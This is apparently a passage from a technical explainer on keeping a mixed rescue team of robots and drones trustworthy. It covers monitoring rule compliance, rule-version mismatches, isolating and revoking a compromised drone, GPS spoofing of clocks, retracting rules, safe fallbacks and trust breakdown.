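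Each robot sees only part of the warehouse, which makes it hard to judge whether another robot is following the rules. Suppose forklift 1 sees forklift 2 stop at a crossing that looks empty. Forklift 2 may have stopped for a vehicle hidden behind the shelves, so forklift 1 searches for any arrangement of unseen vehicles that would explain the stop. If it finds none, forklift 2 has broken the rules. If the only explanation is a vehicle in the hidden aisle, forklift 1 compares its view with those of other robots, and one that can see the aisle may report it empty. Under suitable conditions, the robots all reach the verdict that a central observer with complete information would reach. The method assumes that they exchange honest information and that no accomplice invents a hidden vehicle.

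Software can generate these monitors automatically from the rules, so a monitor is only as up to date as its rules. Suppose the rover has properly adopted the rule about entering corridors without approval, but drone C still uses the old rule. When drone C sees the rover enter corridor 4 without approval, the entry fits none of the old rules, so the rover looks like an intruder.

Mixing versions of a rule that coordinates movement is dangerous in itself. Suppose one forklift has switched from giving way to traffic on its right to giving way to traffic on its left, while another still follows the old rule. If the first approaches from the second's right, both stop, but if it approaches from the second's left, both keep going and may collide.

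The team therefore has to share rule versions. When the rover adopts a rule, it could send the others a notice with the rule's text, the machines it covers, and its start and expiry times. The others can then update their monitors without adopting the rule themselves. The operator has to sign the notice, because otherwise a compromised drone could announce a rule that permits whatever it is about to do. For rules such as giving way, all the machines must switch at the same moment or keep clear of crossings during the change.

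A machine behind concrete may miss the notice of a rule change. Before drone C accuses the rover, it should ask which version of the rule the rover is using and check the operator's signature. Drone C could also spend a few minutes tolerating behaviour that fits either version, but an attacker can exploit that. If the old gas limit was 5% and the new one is 10%, a machine with no authority to use the new rule could enter at 7% without raising an alarm.

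### Isolation and false accusations

Suppose drone A really is compromised, and the rover has strong evidence of it. The rover's quickest response is to isolate the drone by no longer acting on its messages or relying on it for tasks. The rover can do this alone and reverse it later. Vojnar, Bierska and Buhnova, in *Trust Management Framework for Multi-Robot Systems*, suggest that isolating a misbehaving robot may stop an attack on the team's communications from spreading. Francos and colleagues tested permanent removal, but they also list milder options, including temporary quarantine, lower priority for tasks, and readmission after further evidence.

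To isolate drone A, the whole team must agree, but drone A can accuse other members in return. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) describes a method that needs no central authority. A robot that detects misbehaviour signs an accusation, and the others relay it until all honest robots have the same set of accusations. Each then runs the same matching procedure, which selects as many pairs of accuser and accused as possible without using any robot twice, and derives the blocklist from these pairs.

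The method assumes that honest robots accuse only bad ones, so in every pair either the accused is bad or the accuser lied. If the team blocks both members of each selected pair, a bad robot can get at most one honest robot blocked, however many it accuses. Suppose drone A falsely accuses the rover, drone B and drone C. All three accusations involve drone A, so the procedure can select only one of them, and the team loses drone A and one honest machine. That loss would halve a team of four but barely reduce a swarm of a hundred.

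The assumption that either the accuser or the accused must be bad fails when robots are using different versions of the rules. If drone C has missed the notice of a rule change and accuses the rover as a result, neither robot is bad. Blocking both would leave drone B alone with drone A. In a team this small, an accusation should only lower the accused machine's trust level until the operator has reviewed the evidence.

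### Revocation behind concrete

Once convinced, the operator cancels drone A's keys and permissions for everyone. A machine can't apply the revocation until the notice arrives, even if its software doesn't have the revocation flaws found in ROS 2. Suppose the operator revokes drone A at 14:00, but the rover is behind concrete and can't receive the notice until 14:25. If drone A is behind the concrete too, it can keep influencing the rover for those 25 minutes.

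Other machines can carry the notice, since the operator has signed it. If the notices are numbered, a rover that has number 6 and then receives number 8 can detect that it has missed one, but it can't detect whether it has missed the latest.

Short-lived permissions let the operator revoke drone A's authority without contacting the rover. The operator gives drone A a new permission every few minutes, each valid for ten minutes, instead of one that lasts until 15:00. To revoke drone A's authority, the operator stops issuing new permissions. If the last one was issued at 13:58, the rover needs only a reliable clock to stop accepting drone A's authority at 14:08.

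Permissions that expire can also shut out honest machines that lose contact. Suppose drone C tries to renew its permission once a minute and each attempt has an even chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 0.1%, but the chance of three in a row is 12.5%, so a three-minute permission would lapse often. In a real building, failures also come in long runs, because a drone that flies behind a thick wall may lose contact for as long as it stays there. One solution is to let riskier powers expire sooner. Drone C's right to propose rules might last five minutes and its right to clear corridors 20, while its right to warn of hazards lasts for the whole mission.

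Expiry times also give an attacker a reason to interfere with clocks. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) points out that spoofing can falsify a receiver's time as well as its position. If the rover sets its clock by GPS, a false signal could turn the clock back from 14:10 to 14:00 and make drone A's expired permission valid again. The rover should therefore keep its own clock running during the mission and not set it back. A false signal that moves the clock forward would make permissions expire early, which interrupts cooperation but gives nobody extra authority.

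### Retracting a rule that two drones supplied

Revocation stops drone A's future messages but leaves in place the rules it has already supplied. For example, drones A and B might each send the rover the corridor rule, which the rover adopts and stores as a single copy.

As with Jason's plan labels, a plain list of senders doesn't show whether drone B only forwarded the rule. The rover should instead record each set of sources that is enough to support the rule:

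- if drone B worked the rule out from its own observations: {A} or {B};
- if drone B forwarded drone A's rule: {A} or {A, B}.

To retract drone A's contribution, the rover deletes every set that contains A. In the first case {B} remains, so the rule still has support. In the second case no set remains, so the rover must delete the rule. Johan de Kleer described this kind of bookkeeping in 1986 and called it assumption-based truth maintenance.

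Even when {B} remains, the rover has to check the rule's authority again. If the operator had authorised only drone A to propose rules that waive approval, drone B's support doesn't authorise the rule, and the rover returns it to the operator. Drone B may also have worked out its version partly from drone A's corridor log, in which case its support is {A, B}.

The rover then has to retract whatever it derived from the rule and from drone A's other messages. The table shows this for the case where drone B only forwarded the rule.

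| Item in the rover's memory | What supports it | What the rover does |
|---|---|---|
| The corridor rule | {A} or {A, B} | Deletes it |
| "Corridor 3 needs no approval" | The rule, drone C's gas reading and the rover's floor scan | Deletes it, but keeps the reading and the scan |
| A route to the survivor through corridor 3 | The conclusion about corridor 3 | Plans the route again |
| "Nobody is in corridor 4" | The rover's own camera | Keeps it |
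| A trust score of 0.8 for drone C | Drone A's opinion of drone C | Resets it to 0.5 |

The rover keeps its observation about corridor 4 even though it entered the corridor under the bad rule, because the camera's evidence doesn't depend on why the rover was there. If the rover has passed the rule on, it must also send the retraction to every recipient, so it has to record who they are.

The operator may not know when the attacker took over drone A. Messages sent before the takeover may be sound, but if the operator guesses too late a time, bad rules will stay in place. It is safer to retract everything drone A has sent since the last good evidence that it was sound, which may mean everything since launch.

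### Falling back to a safe default

If the rover is inside corridor 3 when the notice arrives, it should switch to a fallback that its designers prepared before it updates its memory, because deleting the rule doesn't get it out of the corridor.

The right fallback depends on the machine's body. In a comparison of robot types, Sabouri rates recovery from failure as trivial for a wheeled robot, which can stop where it is. A four-legged robot has to keep balancing and can fall within 50 milliseconds if its sensor data go wrong. A drone that fails in the air will probably be destroyed. A single "stop" command for a mixed team would therefore be dangerous. A tracked rover can stop, or back out if there is gas, but a walking robot might need to lie down and a drone might need to land.

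The fallback must also avoid any suspect input. Hovering in place is unsafe during GPS spoofing if the drone uses GPS to hold its position, as the White Sands drone did when false signals pushed it down. Shepard and colleagues recommend combining spoofing detection with a mode that works without GPS, though they warn that no defence is foolproof.

The team also needs a fallback for making decisions. The rover can return to asking for approval at every corridor until the operator has resolved the problem. The team can also assign each machine to the nearest unsearched corridor instead of relying on a plan that an undetected bad member could disrupt.

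Drone B, whose receiver had picked up false signals, can rejoin the team once its positions are reliable again. The effects of spoofing can continue after the false signals stop, according to FAA advice quoted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*. A briefing published by ICAO (2024), the UN's aviation agency, adds that a receiver may look normal afterwards but still contain false data. Before the team uses drone B's positions again, the operator should restart its receiver and compare the position it reports with landmarks at several places.

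### When nobody cooperates any more

Too much distrust can also end a mission. Francos and colleagues' fleet needed about 35 honest vehicles to keep up with demand, so wrongly removing even one could leave passengers waiting. A team of four that wrongly removes one honest machine loses a quarter of its members.

Distrust can also spread by itself. Kantert (2018), in *Guided Self-Organisation in Open Distributed Systems*, studied networks whose members do work for one another, such as computers that share large calculations. Members rate one another well for accepting work and badly for refusing it. If a few members submit work but never do any, the network soon isolates them, but if many join at once, they overload it. Honest members then start refusing work and receive bad ratings for it, which leads others to refuse work from them. In the end every member works alone. Kantert calls this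 a trust breakdown, and the network usually doesn't recover from it without help.

The same thing could happen between the rover and drone C. Suppose the rover has counted eight successes and two failures for drone C, a score of 0.75. False requests then keep drone C so busy that it refuses seven requests from the rover. If the rover counts each refusal as a failure, drone C's score falls to 9/19, or about 0.47. With a threshold of 0.5, the rover stops helping drone C, and drone C lowers the rover's score in turn, even though neither machine has sent a false report.

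In Kantert's solution, the members elect a manager that monitors the pattern of ratings and changes the rules of cooperation for everyone. In a sensor network under attack, this kept the share of delivered messages above 95%, compared with 30% without it. The manager can also make it harder for new members to join during an attack and easier at other times. In a test with computers that jointly rendered film images, the results stayed almost entirely correct as long as colluding attackers made up no more than half of the members. When attackers were in the majority, an existing system did slightly better than Kantert's.

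In the rescue team, the operator could act as this manager, but only for machines within radio range. The rover can lower the risk by itself if it counts only tasks that drone C accepted and then failed to do. Drone C could still avoid work by refusing every task, so the rover should keep a separate count of refusals and use it to decide which machine to ask first. The rover should also keep accepting hazard warnings from drone C when drone C's score is low, because ignoring them could cause it to miss a gas leak.
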